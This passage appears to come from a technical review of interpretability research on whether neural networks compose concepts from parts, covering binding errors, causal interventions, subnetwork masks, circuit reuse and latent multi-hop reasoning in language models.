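Savietto and colleagues tested binding by asking models whether a drawing of 2 to 40 shapes contained a particular object, such as a purple heart. For each drawing, they found the object whose vector was most similar to the target's and recorded the similarity. They then grouped the drawings by similarity and calculated the accuracy for each group. The more similar the object was, the more often the models missed a target that was present or reported one that was absent. The correlation between similarity and accuracy was −0.90 in Qwen and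 InternVL and −0.97 in Gemma when the target was present, and −0.83, −0.88 and −0.69 respectively when it was absent.

Savietto and colleagues attribute these errors to interference between overlapping vectors. The correlations are consistent with this but don't establish it. Purple stars and red hearts have vectors similar to a purple heart's because each shares a part with it, but sharing a part could make the search harder for some other reason. Correlations between group averages also tend to be stronger than correlations between individual drawings.

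*Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) examined how one model, Qwen2-VL-7B, distinguishes between objects. The model was given a picture of several objects and had to complete a caption that described all but one of them. At the end of the caption, the remaining object's position was easiest to detect around layers 19 and 20. Its colour and shape became clear only later, around layers 23 to 27. This suggests that the model first determines the object's position and then uses it to look up the object's features.

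To test this, they took pictures of two objects and copied activations between them from attention heads, the components that move information from one place in the input to another. When the second picture showed the same objects with their positions swapped, copying the heads that encode position should make the model use the wrong position and name the colour of the object that the caption had already described. The heads with this effect were mainly in layers 18 to 21. When the second picture had a different object in the missing object's place, copying the heads that retrieve features should make the model name the new object's colour. Those heads were mainly in layers 21 to 27.

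Assouel and colleagues then swapped two objects' position information directly. For each pair of positions, they calculated the average difference between the vectors that attention uses to find the corresponding patches. They added this difference at one object's patches and subtracted it at the other's. When asked for one object's colour, the model gave the other object's colour in 93% to 99% of cases, depending on the pair of positions. The swap worked in layers 21 to 28 but was much less effective in earlier layers alone or in all layers at once.

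Binding errors were more common when objects shared colours and shapes, and the position information was weaker in those pictures. The researchers replaced the layer 18 activations at the end of the caption with average activations from pictures of more distinct objects, where the missing object was in the same position. In three-by-three grids, accuracy rose from 89% to 94%, compared with 99% for the more distinct objects. In four-by-four grids, it rose from 59% to 70%, compared with 79%.

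As in the cross-layer experiment, improving an earlier representation partly restored the later answer. Assouel and colleagues call the mechanism symbol-like because a position can point to an object whatever its colour or shape. But the mechanism uses a position to find "red" and "square", and neither is made from the position. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the two parts produce "red square".

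### When a successful swap is misleading

Researchers can also train a swap to succeed. In distributed alignment search, they choose how many dimensions a variable should occupy and learn a rotation of the activation space. For each pair of inputs, they rotate both vectors, copy the chosen coordinates from one to the other, rotate the result back, and let the network continue. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation until the network's answers match those of a symbolic model. The share of matching answers on new pairs is called interchange intervention accuracy. This method can find variables spread over many units, as it did in the network that compared pairs of objects. But *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement with a symbolic model under interventions doesn't in itself show where the network represents each variable.

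The main objection to this approach concerns mappings that are more flexible than rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with unrestricted mappings, almost any network can match almost any algorithm for the task it performs. They assume that the network solves the task, has room for the algorithm's variables, gives every input its own activation vector in each layer, and can produce every possible output from each layer. A sufficiently complicated mapping can then work like a lookup table, identifying the two inputs from their vectors and supplying an activation vector that makes the network give the algorithm's answer after the swap.

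In their experiments, flexible mappings succeeded even where networks couldn't do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". With a flexible mapping, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. Linear mappings came close to 100% only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy during training roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task. But they sometimes scored higher than the model did without any intervention, so even a linear mapping may itself learn some of the task.

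One reply is to allow only linear mappings. The proof does not apply to these, but the restriction needs independent evidence that the network represents the concept linearly. Another reply is to test the mapping on new data. Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping with one set of names, and it failed when they tested it with another.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts that, with unrestricted mappings, every network that meets the conditions implements every suitable algorithm. But it argues that each mapping still gives real control over the network, because it specifies which change will produce which result. It also notes that the mappings can be extremely hard to find in practice. This is a reasonable defence of unrestricted mappings if the aim is to control a network. It doesn't help much to show whether a network builds a dax from its parts, because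 a complicated mapping could do the combining instead of the network.

Even when the search is restricted to linear mappings, there is a risk that a mapping will combine a direction that carries information the network doesn't use with one that controls its answer, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. Their example is a language model with an added unit that encodes the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Suppose that this unit is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and that a separate direction that determines the verb is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The vectors for "the man" and "the woman" are then (−2, −1) and (2, −1), and the model follows both with "is".

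Now suppose the search returns the diagonal direction (1, 1). Swapping the value for "the woman" into the sentence about the man adds (2, 2) to his vector, which becomes (0, 1). The second number is now positive, so the model answers "are". Gender seems to control the verb, although the model never uses the gender unit. Sutter and colleagues also found such features in real models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that a successful swap is necessary but not sufficient evidence that a network uses a feature.

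In the gender example, we can see the mistake from the model's ordinary answers, which use "is" after both "man" and "woman". A similar mistake with daxes would be harder to notice. Suppose a late layer contains a copy of "horizontal" that the network doesn't use. A learned mapping could combine this copy with the direction that determines the class name, and the swaps would then produce the same names as if the network did use the copy.

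Class averages are less likely to cause this problem, because researchers calculate them without using the network's answers. If singular and plural subjects are equally common for both genders, the difference between the averages for "woman" and "man" is (4, 0). A swap along that direction correctly leaves the verb unchanged. If researchers train a mapping for the picture test, they should train it on swaps between some classes and test it on the others.

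## Looking for reusable parts in the weights

Activations change with every picture, but the weights that produce them stay the same after training. A researcher can study the weights instead of editing activations, by looking for the ones that perform one part of a task, deleting them, and seeing what the network can no longer do. Such a set of weights is called a subnetwork.

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) argue that studying units alone can be misleading, because a unit may only carry a signal, as a wire does. For example, addition and multiplication could use the same units but different weights, and so share no computation.

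### Separating the two halves of a rule

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained networks to find the odd one out among four pictures, each containing two shapes. In three of the pictures, one shape is inside the other and touches it. The fourth breaks this rule. A network could check the rule with two separate subroutines, one for whether a shape is inside the other and one for whether the shapes touch.

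The test for "inside" works as follows:

1. Train a network on the full rule, then freeze its weights.
2. Learn a mask that keeps some weights and deletes the rest, so that the remaining subnetwork can find the one picture where neither shape is inside the other. Contact varies freely in these problems, so it is no help.
3. Test the subnetwork on two new kinds of problem. In "inside" problems, the odd picture has contact but no shape inside the other. In "contact" problems, the odd picture has one shape inside the other but no contact. The other three pictures always follow the full rule.
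4. Reverse the mask, which deletes the subnetwork and keeps everything else, and run both tests again.

A mask consists of zeros and ones, and gradient descent can't adjust those in small steps. Lepori and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by σ(βs), where s is a trainable number and σ is a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1. As training goes on, they increase β, which pushes σ(βs) towards either 0 or 1. The training minimises

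error on the "inside" problems + λ · Σ σ(βs),

where the sum covers all the weights under the mask and λ is 10⁻⁸. Keeping all 28 million of these weights in one of their networks would add about 0.28 to the total, so the search favours small subnetworks.

The accuracies in this table are invented to illustrate the two possible outcomes. Guessing gives 25%.

| Network and test | "Inside" problems | "Contact" problems |
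|---|---|---|
| Compositional, only the "inside" subnetwork kept | 95% | 25% |
| Compositional, "inside" subnetwork deleted | 25% | 95% |
| Template, only the "inside" subnetwork kept | 70% | 70% |
| Template, "inside" subnetwork deleted | 40% | 40% |

In a compositional network, the subroutines for "inside" and "in contact" have separate weights, so deleting one leaves the other working. A template network has learned only the combination "inside and in contact", so any deletion should harm both judgments equally.

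### What the deletions showed

Lepori and colleagues tested two residual networks, Resnet50 and the larger Wide Resnet50, on three rules, each pairing two of the concepts inside, contact and number (how many shapes a picture contains). They also tested BERT-Small, a four-layer language model, on sentences. In one task, three sentences had a singular subject and a singular verb, while the fourth had either a plural subject or a plural verb. They trained three networks for each task. They excluded a vision transformer because it didn't learn the picture tasks well enough, reaching 86% on number and contact but no more than 54% on the other two rules.

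The results mostly fit the compositional pattern. In all 16 combinations of network type, task and subroutine, the subnetwork was significantly better at its own subroutine than at the other one. The deletion results were less consistent, with a statistically significant difference between the two kinds of problem in eight of the 16 combinations (three of six for Resnet50, two of six for Wide Resnet50 and three of four for BERT-Small). Each result comes from only three trained networks, so a real effect could easily miss significance, and the significance tests themselves are not very reliable.

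One of the clearest contrasts was in the ResNet50 networks trained on number and contact. Deleting the contact subnetwork harmed performance on contact much more than on number, but deleting the number subnetwork did not have the opposite effect. Lepori and colleagues suggest that contact had a small, modular subnetwork and that number was spread more widely across the network.

The weight counts don't support calling the subnetworks "small". In two of the three networks, the contact subnetwork kept 31% to 42% of the weights under its mask, while the number subnetwork kept less than 3%. In those two networks, the contact mask also covered only the last part of the network, while the number mask covered all of it. Deleting the number subnetwork therefore removed early weights that both subroutines may have needed, which could explain some of the contrast.

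The masks differed because Lepori and colleagues chose the settings separately for each trained network and subroutine. They tried 24 settings, kept those that produced an accurate subnetwork, and chose the one that separated the subroutines most clearly when they deleted that subnetwork. They ran the final test on separate data, but the results still describe how separable the subroutines are under favourable settings.

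Repeating the search did not always find the same weights. In one Resnet50 trained on "inside" and "number", three searches were run for each concept. For "inside", at least 96% of the weights kept by any of the three masks in each layer were kept by all three. For "number", this overlap ranged from 13% to 52% across layers. The overlap between the "inside" and "number" subnetworks was lower than either in every layer, at 3% to 32%, as one would expect if the two subroutines used mostly different weights.

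BERT-Small networks that started from pretrained weights showed the compositional pattern more reliably, although two of the three failed to learn one of the four sentence tasks. Pretraining had no clear benefit for Resnet50. This may not reflect a general difference between language and vision, because BERT-Small was pretrained on ordinary text and Resnet50 only on the task's own pictures.

### Masks can create what they seem to find

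Suppose an untrained unit receives the same "inside" signal through two connections, with weights of 1 and −1. The signals cancel, so the unit doesn't respond to "inside". A mask that deletes the second connection turns the unit into an "inside" detector, although the intact network had no such detector. A search over millions of weights has many opportunities to create a detector this way.

Lepori and colleagues repeated their searches on networks with random, untrained weights. They again found subnetworks that were better at the subroutine they were selected for than at the other. For Resnet50, none of the six subnetwork results from trained networks differed significantly from the untrained ones. Finding a subnetwork that can detect "inside" is therefore very weak evidence that the trained network used it.

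Deletion gave more informative results. After deletion, an untrained Resnet50 was at chance on both kinds of problem, and untrained BERT-Small networks often showed the opposite of the compositional pattern. The trained networks differed significantly from the untrained ones for all four BERT-Small subroutines and three of the six Resnet50 subroutines. The three exceptions in Resnet50 were the number subroutine of the number–contact rule and both subroutines of the inside–contact rule, which is the main example in *Break It Down*. One of the three Resnet50 networks trained on the inside–contact rule reached only 75.9% accuracy on the task.

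The control is not very demanding for Resnet50, because an untrained network can't do the task even before the deletion and so has no abilities to lose selectively. Lepori and colleagues also reused the settings they had chosen for the trained networks instead of searching for the best ones for the untrained networks. A harder control would be a network trained on number and contact, which would have useful visual features but whose task would not require "inside". If a mask could produce an "inside" detector there just as easily, the detector in the inside–contact network might also be a product of the search for a mask.

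### Separate parts and reused parts

A network can have separate weights for "inside" and "contact" without reusing either. It might have one "inside" detector that it combines with "contact" and another that it combines with "number". Lepori and colleagues trained each network on only one rule, so their experiment could not reveal such duplicates.

Csordás and colleagues tested for duplicates directly. They trained networks to compute a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. Each sum had its own inputs and outputs, but a single adder could have served both. They then learned a mask for each sum. The feedforward network received one pair of numbers at a time, because it couldn't use one adder for two sums at once. The second network was an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes its input over several steps. These were the results of masking the first sum:

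| Network and test | Accuracy on the first sum | Accuracy on the second sum |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, only the first sum's weights kept | 100% | 1% |
| Feedforward, first sum's weights deleted | 20% | 94% |
| LSTM, only the first sum's weights kept | 100% | 1% |
| LSTM, first sum's weights deleted | 2% | 100% |

Guessing would be right 1% of the time, so each network had learned addition twice, in largely separate sets of weights. In another experiment, networks learned to add and multiply using the same inputs and outputs. The two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the layers between them. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on whether the operations are alike. They think this is because reuse requires a network to send different inputs to the same place in the same format, which is hard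 for standard networks to learn.

Duplication may also have little downside when a network has spare weights. Csordás and colleagues trained one network on a series of digit-recognition tasks that differed only in how they scrambled the pixels. A new first layer for each task could have undone the scrambling, allowing the network to reuse the rest of its weights. But the tasks shared few weights until the network ran out of free ones.

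The same study found signs of separate solutions in more complex tasks. In SCAN, a network must translate commands such as "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP". The researchers trained networks on all kinds of commands, then learned masks using only a restricted set, which in one case included "jump" alone but not in combination with other words. The resulting subnetworks did poorly on the missing combinations, although the full networks had learned them. Csordás and colleagues infer that the networks used extra weights for particular combinations rather than relying only on general rules.

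That inference is open to the same objection as any other based on a mask search. The search favours small subnetworks, so it might discard a general rule and keep a shortcut that works on the restricted set. The result shows that some of the network's weights could handle the restricted set without generalising, but the full network may have relied on more general ones.

Csordás and colleagues learned masks for image networks using nine of ten object classes. The masked network did much worse on the omitted class, while its accuracy on the others barely changed. Without the weights specific to aeroplanes, it often classified aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds. Recognising a class therefore depended both on weights specific to that class and on features shared with others.

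Lepori and colleagues reply that the earlier study didn't look for the subroutines themselves. In SCAN, for example, it didn't search for a subnetwork that performs "repeat" regardless of the command. This is a fair objection to concluding that networks lack such parts, but it doesn't apply to the two adders, because there the masks did target the operation. The two studies are compatible if networks often divide a task into parts but build some of those parts more than once.

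### A car detector made from windows and wheels

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives the most direct example of a whole built from parts. In InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a unit in one of the later layers detects cars, and earlier units detect windows and wheels. The weights from these earlier units to the car unit depend on position, so windows excite it near the top of the area it covers and wheels excite it near the bottom.

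The arrangement of the parts matters here, unlike in a dax. A picture with wheels above windows contains the same parts but should excite the car unit less.

Unlike a probe for wheels, the weights are strong evidence of a causal link, because the network uses them to compute the car unit's activation. If a wheel detector has a positive weight to the car unit, more activity in the detector raises the car unit's input, all else being equal.

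The explanation also depends on labelling the units correctly. Olah and colleagues identify what units detect by generating pictures that strongly activate them and looking at photographs that do the same. They acknowledge that some units respond to unrelated things, such as one that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The weights they display also leave out one non-linear step, and many smaller connections remain unexplained.

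Weights alone don't show how much each part contributes on real photographs, because a wheel detector could have a large weight but rarely be active. Olah and colleagues point out that a correct account of a circuit should predict what happens when someone edits its weights, but they report no such edit for the car detector. One could set the weights from the wheel detectors to zero and check whether the car detector responds less to cars with visible wheels but as strongly as before to cars whose wheels are hidden.

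In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. A researcher who looked for a single car unit only in that layer wouldn't find one, and would have little chance of tracing the car feature back to windows and wheels.

### Reuse across tasks in language models

A circuit is a set of connected components that together perform a task. If a language model uses the same components for different tasks, that is evidence of reuse. However, most circuit studies replace or mask activations, not weights.

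In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared two tasks in GPT2-Medium. In one, the model completes a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. In the other, it reads a list of coloured objects and gives the colour of one of them. They replaced attention heads' activations with those from other inputs to see which heads affected the answer. The tasks shared 25 of the 32 most important heads (78%). In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word, and this affects which word later heads copy as the answer.

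The name task also uses three heads that steer the copying heads away from wrong names and a fourth that directly lowers the score of a wrong name. These four heads didn't help in the colour task, where the model was right only 49.6% of the time. When Merullo and colleagues forced the four heads to attend to the wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

The rise in accuracy is weaker evidence of reuse than the effect on later heads, because the researchers had to specify which colours were wrong. The copying heads attended less to those colours, as expected from the circuit for the name task. The same connection between heads therefore worked in a task where the model hadn't been using it successfully.

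Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) studied more closely related tasks in *Circuit Compositions*. They trained a small transformer to perform ten operations on strings of symbols. For each operation, they learned a mask that isolated a circuit by keeping some activations and replacing each of the others with its average. The circuit for "repeat", which outputs a string twice, could also copy a string once with 90% accuracy. The "copy" circuit was the smallest and was mostly contained in the others, which fits the idea that other operations reuse it.

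The circuits for reversing a string, swapping its first and last symbols, and moving its first symbol to the end shared more components than most, but they did relatively poorly on one another's tasks.

Mondorf and colleagues also combined circuits by keeping every activation that belonged to either one. Neither the "repeat" circuit nor the "reverse" circuit could perform "echo", which outputs a string and then its last symbol again, but the combined circuit did so with 78% accuracy. This is weak evidence that the model builds "echo" from "repeat" and "reverse", since there is no obvious way to combine those operations to produce it. The full model had already learned "echo", so the combined circuit may have succeeded because it restored more of the full model. Adding the same number of randomly chosen activations to the "repeat" circuit instead would show whether the "reverse" circuit contributed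 anything specific.

Estimates of reuse also depend on the size of the components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measured how much of the circuit that a language model uses for each input belongs to a consensus circuit for the task. The median was 88.6% for large components but 3.9% for individual neurons. An attention head contains many weights, so the 78% overlap in GPT2-Medium could likewise hide differences within the shared heads. According to the study, reuse also doesn't by itself show that a circuit matters for the task.

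*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) selected attention heads using symbolic prompts, found that these heads also affected answers to prompts in ordinary language, and presents this as evidence of partial reuse. But both kinds of prompt required a yes-or-no answer, so the shared heads might weigh evidence or just produce the answer. The copying heads in GPT2-Medium raise a similar doubt, because both tasks studied in that model end with copying a word from the prompt.

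### How these results fit with the 2022 failure

Finding separable subnetworks doesn't contradict Lovering and Pavlick's failed causal test, because they edited the final vector, just before a linear classifier, whereas a mask can delete weights in any layer it covers. If the final vector holds only an unused copy of "horizontal", removing that copy won't change the network's output. But deleting the early weights that detect layout would make the network confuse horizontal and vertical classes.

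Lepori and colleagues also point out that their method doesn't rely on probes, so it avoids the incomplete removal that makes the 2022 result hard to interpret. But researchers still have to train the mask, and that training could create a function that the network didn't use. The tasks also differ. Lepori and colleagues trained every network on its rule, which joined only two properties, while three of the five encoders in the 2022 study had never learned the 18 classes.

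A mask search on the two encoders that did learn those classes would allow a closer comparison and could also test for reuse. The researcher would learn a mask for layout using only clean ovals, delete those weights, and test the network on all 18 classes. If the network could no longer tell horizontal from vertical in any class but still recognised shape and stroke, it would be using the same layout weights for every combination. If it lost the distinction only for clean ovals, it would have separate weights for that combination, as Csordás and colleagues found for the two sums.

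## Checking whether language models compute the intermediate step

A person asked for the birth year of a book's author would usually recall the author first and then the year. A language model given *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* might likewise represent "John Boyne" before producing "1971". Or it might map the title directly to the year, as a template system maps a picture directly to "dax".

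Researchers write the first step as f, which maps a book title to its author, and the second as g, which maps an author to a birth year. For a title x, the answer is g(f(x)), and the author, f(x), is the intermediate variable. The model would need this value for the second step and could then discard it. Unlike "horizontal", which is part of the meaning of "dax", the author is not a constituent concept, because John Boyne is not part of the meaning of "1971". The steps also have to happen in order, because the model can't look up an author's birth year before it has the author.

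As with daxes, researchers still have to test whether the model uses the intermediate representation, since it could represent the author and get the year some other way. But these tasks have an advantage over pictures of daxes, in which the ovals are already visible. The question doesn't include the author's name, so if a researcher finds "John Boyne" represented inside the model, the model retrieved it.

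### The compositionality gap

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) tested language models on 18 two-step tasks, including chains of facts, arithmetic, and translating a word's antonym. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and a new input, usually with no description of the task. In one task, the model received ten book titles, each followed by its author's birth year, and then an eleventh title.

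They measured the compositionality gap, a term that Press and colleagues introduced in 2022. Among the examples where a model gets every step right separately, the gap is the share where it gets the composition wrong. A model that names Boyne as the author, and gives 1971 as Boyne's birth year, but gives the wrong year for the title, has failed in this way. Khandelwal and Pavlick compared models on four of the tasks, with 100 examples each:

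| Models compared | Gap for the first | Gap for the second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2 with 1 billion and 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini, a reasoning model | 49% | 18% |

Larger models had smaller gaps, but the improvement levelled off, and the gap didn't shrink between Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and the instruction-tuned version with 405 billion. These models date from 2024 or 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to the newest ones. The reasoning models could also work through the steps in text before answering, so their smaller gaps don't show that they compose facts better internally.

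Part of the gap may arise because a two-step rule is harder to infer from ten examples than a one-step rule. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster with model size, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama came much closer to closing it.

### Reading the intermediate step with the logit lens

The gap concerns failures, but Khandelwal and Pavlick studied how models succeed. They looked for the intermediate variable inside the models, mainly in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.

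A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words (this sense is unrelated to Fodor's "tokening"). It keeps a vector for each position in the text, and every layer adds to that vector. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this matrix to a vector from an earlier layer to rank the tokens partway through the computation.

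Khandelwal and Pavlick recorded the reciprocal rank of each relevant word at each layer. This is 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and 0.1 for tenth. They found two patterns among the correct answers:

- **Compositional:** the intermediate value appears before the answer. When the task was to give the Spanish for a word's antonym, as in "bogus", "authentic", "auténtico", the English antonym became readable before its translation.
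- **Direct:** the answer appears without any sign of the intermediate value. When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, as in *Cape Fear*, Martin Scorsese, 1942, no director became readable before the year.

Most examples clearly fitted one pattern or the other. In 82% of them, the highest reciprocal rank of the intermediate value was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. Adding 10 and doubling had a different signature from adding 100 and doubling, although the two tasks have the same structure. A model could also solve the first task by doubling and then adding 20, so Khandelwal and Pavlick counted either intermediate value as a sign of composition.

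The presence of a readable intermediate value was only weakly related to accuracy across tasks (r² = 0.22). Models often answered correctly without one and often answered incorrectly with one.

### Why some tasks might skip the step

Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that a model skips the intermediate step when training has arranged its vectors so that adding one fixed vector to the question's vector gives roughly the answer's vector. They took the model's initial vector for each input, x, and the answer's vector in the final matrix, y. For each task, they fitted a single vector v on 100 examples so that x + v was close to y, then tested it on the rest using cosine similarity.

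Signs of an intermediate value were weaker in tasks that the shift fitted better, with an r² of 0.65. In four other models, r² ranged from 0.61 to 0.75. If the same shift takes every film to its director's birth year, the model can find the year without representing the director.

This explanation is promising, but the evidence for it is limited. Only 12 of the 18 tasks were included for the main model, because it answered too few questions correctly on the others, and three of those 12 began with the same step, finding an antonym. When Khandelwal and Pavlick replaced the logit lens with another way of reading the vectors, r² fell to 0.30.

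Cosine similarity may also be too lenient. If the vectors for different birth years are close together, a shift to the middle of the group will score well for every film without identifying the right year for any of them. A better test would be whether x + v is closer to the vector for the correct year than to those for other years.

### Copying the intermediate value into another task

In an appendix to the same study, Khandelwal and Pavlick tested whether the readable intermediate values affect the answers. They used pairs of tasks with the same first step, such as antonym-to-Spanish and antonym-to-German. They ran the German task on one word, recorded the vector at the point where the intermediate value was most readable, and copied that vector into a run of the Spanish task on a different word.

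Suppose the German run is on "philosophical", whose antonym in the data is "practical", and the Spanish run is on "bogus". If the copied vector carries "practical" and the later layers translate whatever antonym they receive, the Spanish run should now produce "práctico". The table gives the average changes across many pairs of words, probably in reciprocal rank, with these words as an illustration:

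| Possible answer | Illustration | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Original antonym in Spanish | auténtico | −0.95 |
| Original antonym in German | authentisch | −0.40 |
| New antonym in Spanish | práctico | +0.20 |
| New antonym in German | praktisch | +0.24 |

The rise for "práctico" is the best evidence that the antonym has a causal role. Neither run would have produced that word alone, because it takes the antonym from one and the language from the other. But the rise is small compared with the fall for "auténtico", so copying the vector suppressed the original answer far more than it promoted the new one. The rise for "praktisch" suggests that the vector also carried the German answer, or the information that the target language was German, which is a drawback of copying a whole vector instead of only the part that represents the antonym.

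The effects were smaller for tasks that went from a product to its company and then to the company's headquarters or chief executive. They were larger for examples with a readable intermediate value than without one. In the arithmetic tasks, copying mostly lowered the original answer and raised the other task's final answer, so the vector may simply have carried that answer. The experiment therefore supports a causal role for the intermediate step in the antonym tasks, but provides much weaker support in the other tasks.

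### Earlier studies of chained facts

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues studied LLaMA-2 in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), using prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They first used the logit lens to measure how strongly the model represented Stevie Wonder at the end of the phrase about the singer. At the best layer, this signal was stronger with "the singer of 'Superstition'" than with "the singer of 'Thriller'" in 71% to 78% of such comparisons, depending on model size. Chance would be 50%.

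A song title alone might make a model recall the singer, so they also compared "the singer of 'Superstition'" with phrases such as "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". The signal for the intermediate answer, here Stevie Wonder, was stronger with the "singer" phrase in 63% to 76% of cases, so the recall depended partly on the question.

For the second step, they calculated what would happen if they changed the activations very slightly to strengthen the signal for Stevie Wonder, the intermediate answer. In 61% to 65% of cases, this would make the model's output more similar to its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They measured only the direction of this tiny effect, not how often the answer changed.

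Both signs occurred together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. Yang and colleagues treat this as moderate evidence of two-step reasoning. However, if the two signs were unrelated, they would still often occur together because each is common. In the smallest model, 71% of 64% is about 45%, and the observed peak was 46%. The evidence was stronger for some kinds of question. For up to 12 of the 52 kinds, both signs occurred together in more than 64% of prompts. (The abstract gives a figure of 80%, which is the threshold for each step separately.)

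Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, gave six models prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To read a vector, they inserted it into a second prompt, which listed names with short descriptions, and let the model continue the text. If the model then described John Lennon, they concluded that the vector represented him.

Biran and colleagues could read the intermediate person or thing from the models' internal representations at the end of the first phrase in 46% to 75% of correctly answered queries and in 41% to 78% of wrongly answered ones. Representing the intermediate step was therefore not enough for a correct answer. The final answer usually became readable later, at the end of the prompt. They propose that models sometimes finish the first step too late, when the remaining layers no longer contain the fact that the second step needs.

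To test this, they took a vector from a later layer and put it back into an earlier layer of the same prompt, which gave the model more layers to finish the computation. This "back-patching" corrected 32% to 66% of the wrong answers. But they counted an answer as corrected if any pair of source and target layers worked. A 32-layer model has up to 496 such pairs, so some successes may have been lucky. The result would be more convincing if back-patching unrelated vectors rarely produced the right answer. The experiment also changes only when the model processes the intermediate value, so it can't show that a different performer would lead to a different spouse.

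Wang, Yue and colleagues found a similar two-step circuit in 2024 in a small model they had trained from scratch on synthetic facts. *Internal Chain-of-Thought* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined the logit lens with causal interventions and, according to Khandelwal and Pavlick, consistently found a compositional signature across its tasks. The direct signatures in Khandelwal and Pavlick's own study may partly reflect their prompts. They left out descriptions such as "the singer" because these encourage the model to represent the singer as an intermediate step.

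*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether models resolve the steps of chained facts in layer order. This affects how to interpret logit lens results, because a model could represent the intermediate value alongside or after the answer without using it to compute the answer.

### Changing the intermediate fact

Swapping the intermediate step for another gives stronger evidence than reading it out, because the swap should produce a particular new answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal features for Texas that contributed to the answer, "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the answer became "Sacramento". They also found a shortcut that skipped the intermediate step and operated alongside the two-step route. This was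 a case study, so it doesn't estimate how often such swaps work.

Two studies from 2026 approach the problem using global workspace theory, a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its information available to many specialised processes at once. In a language model, an intermediate value that several later steps can use would play a similar role.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduce the Jacobian lens to find such values. The logit lens assumes that a direction in an early layer means the same as it does in the last layer. The Jacobian lens instead estimates how a small change at layer ℓ affects the last layer, averaged over a thousand prompts:

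J = average of ∂h(last) / ∂h(ℓ),

where h is the model's vector at each layer. Multiplying a vector by J before applying the final matrix gives a ranking of words that the vector tends to make the model produce, either immediately or later. The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves the vector unchanged.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy an unrelated sentence while working out 3² − 2. The lens showed "nine" in intermediate layers and "seven" in later ones. This is a clear example of an intermediate value that never appears in the output, but the readout alone doesn't show that the model used "nine" to reach "seven".

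Gurnee and colleagues also swapped concepts when the model had to think of something and name it. Replacing "soccer" with "rugby", for example, made the model name rugby as the sport it had thought of. Across many categories, the new word reached the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials. These swaps changed the concept the model was about to name, so they are weaker evidence about intermediate steps than the change from Austin to Sacramento.

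In the same experiment, the success rate depended heavily on which part of a concept's vector the researchers swapped. It was 59% when they swapped only the part that the lens could express in a few words, and 5% when they swapped the rest, which made up about 93% of the vector's variance.

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, extended the Jacobian lens to models that process pictures. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B a national flag and asked for the country's capital. The country's name appears in neither the picture nor the question, so it is an intermediate variable.

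They first tried exchanging the directions for two country names, "Canada" and "Australia". This changed the model's answer when it was asked which country the flag belonged to, but it still gave the capital as "Ottawa". They then represented each country with the 25 words whose directions together best reconstructed its vector. For Canada, these included "maple" as well as "Canada" and "Canadian". Replacing the part of the vector along all these directions changed the model's answer for the capital to "Canberra".

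Across the flags, even five such words per country were enough to redirect nearly every capital, but a set of about eight words that all named the country, such as its translations and adjectives, redirected fewer than half. As in the colour swaps, a poor choice of directions could have hidden a concept the model used.

These swaps may have transferred some of the answer too. Huang and Wang took the replacement values from a run in which the model saw the Australian flag and answered the same question about the capital. By the later layers, that run's vectors would already represent Canberra. They excluded words for the capital when choosing directions, but the direction for "Australia" may overlap with the one for "Canberra". Taking the values from a run in which the question wasn't about the capital would reduce this risk.

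They also tested whether the country's representation was necessary and sufficient for the model to name the capital. To test necessity, they replaced the country part of the flag run with values from a run on a plain grey picture. To test sufficiency, they put the country part from the flag run into the grey run. With 35 words per country, this second swap recovered about 85% of the capitals. But the country part was both necessary and sufficient in only 15% of cases.

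The model could therefore use the country to find the capital, but it usually didn't depend on the part of its representation that encoded the country. It may have also represented the country elsewhere, or gone directly from the flag to the capital. Across nine models from three families, the larger models in each family depended less on that part.

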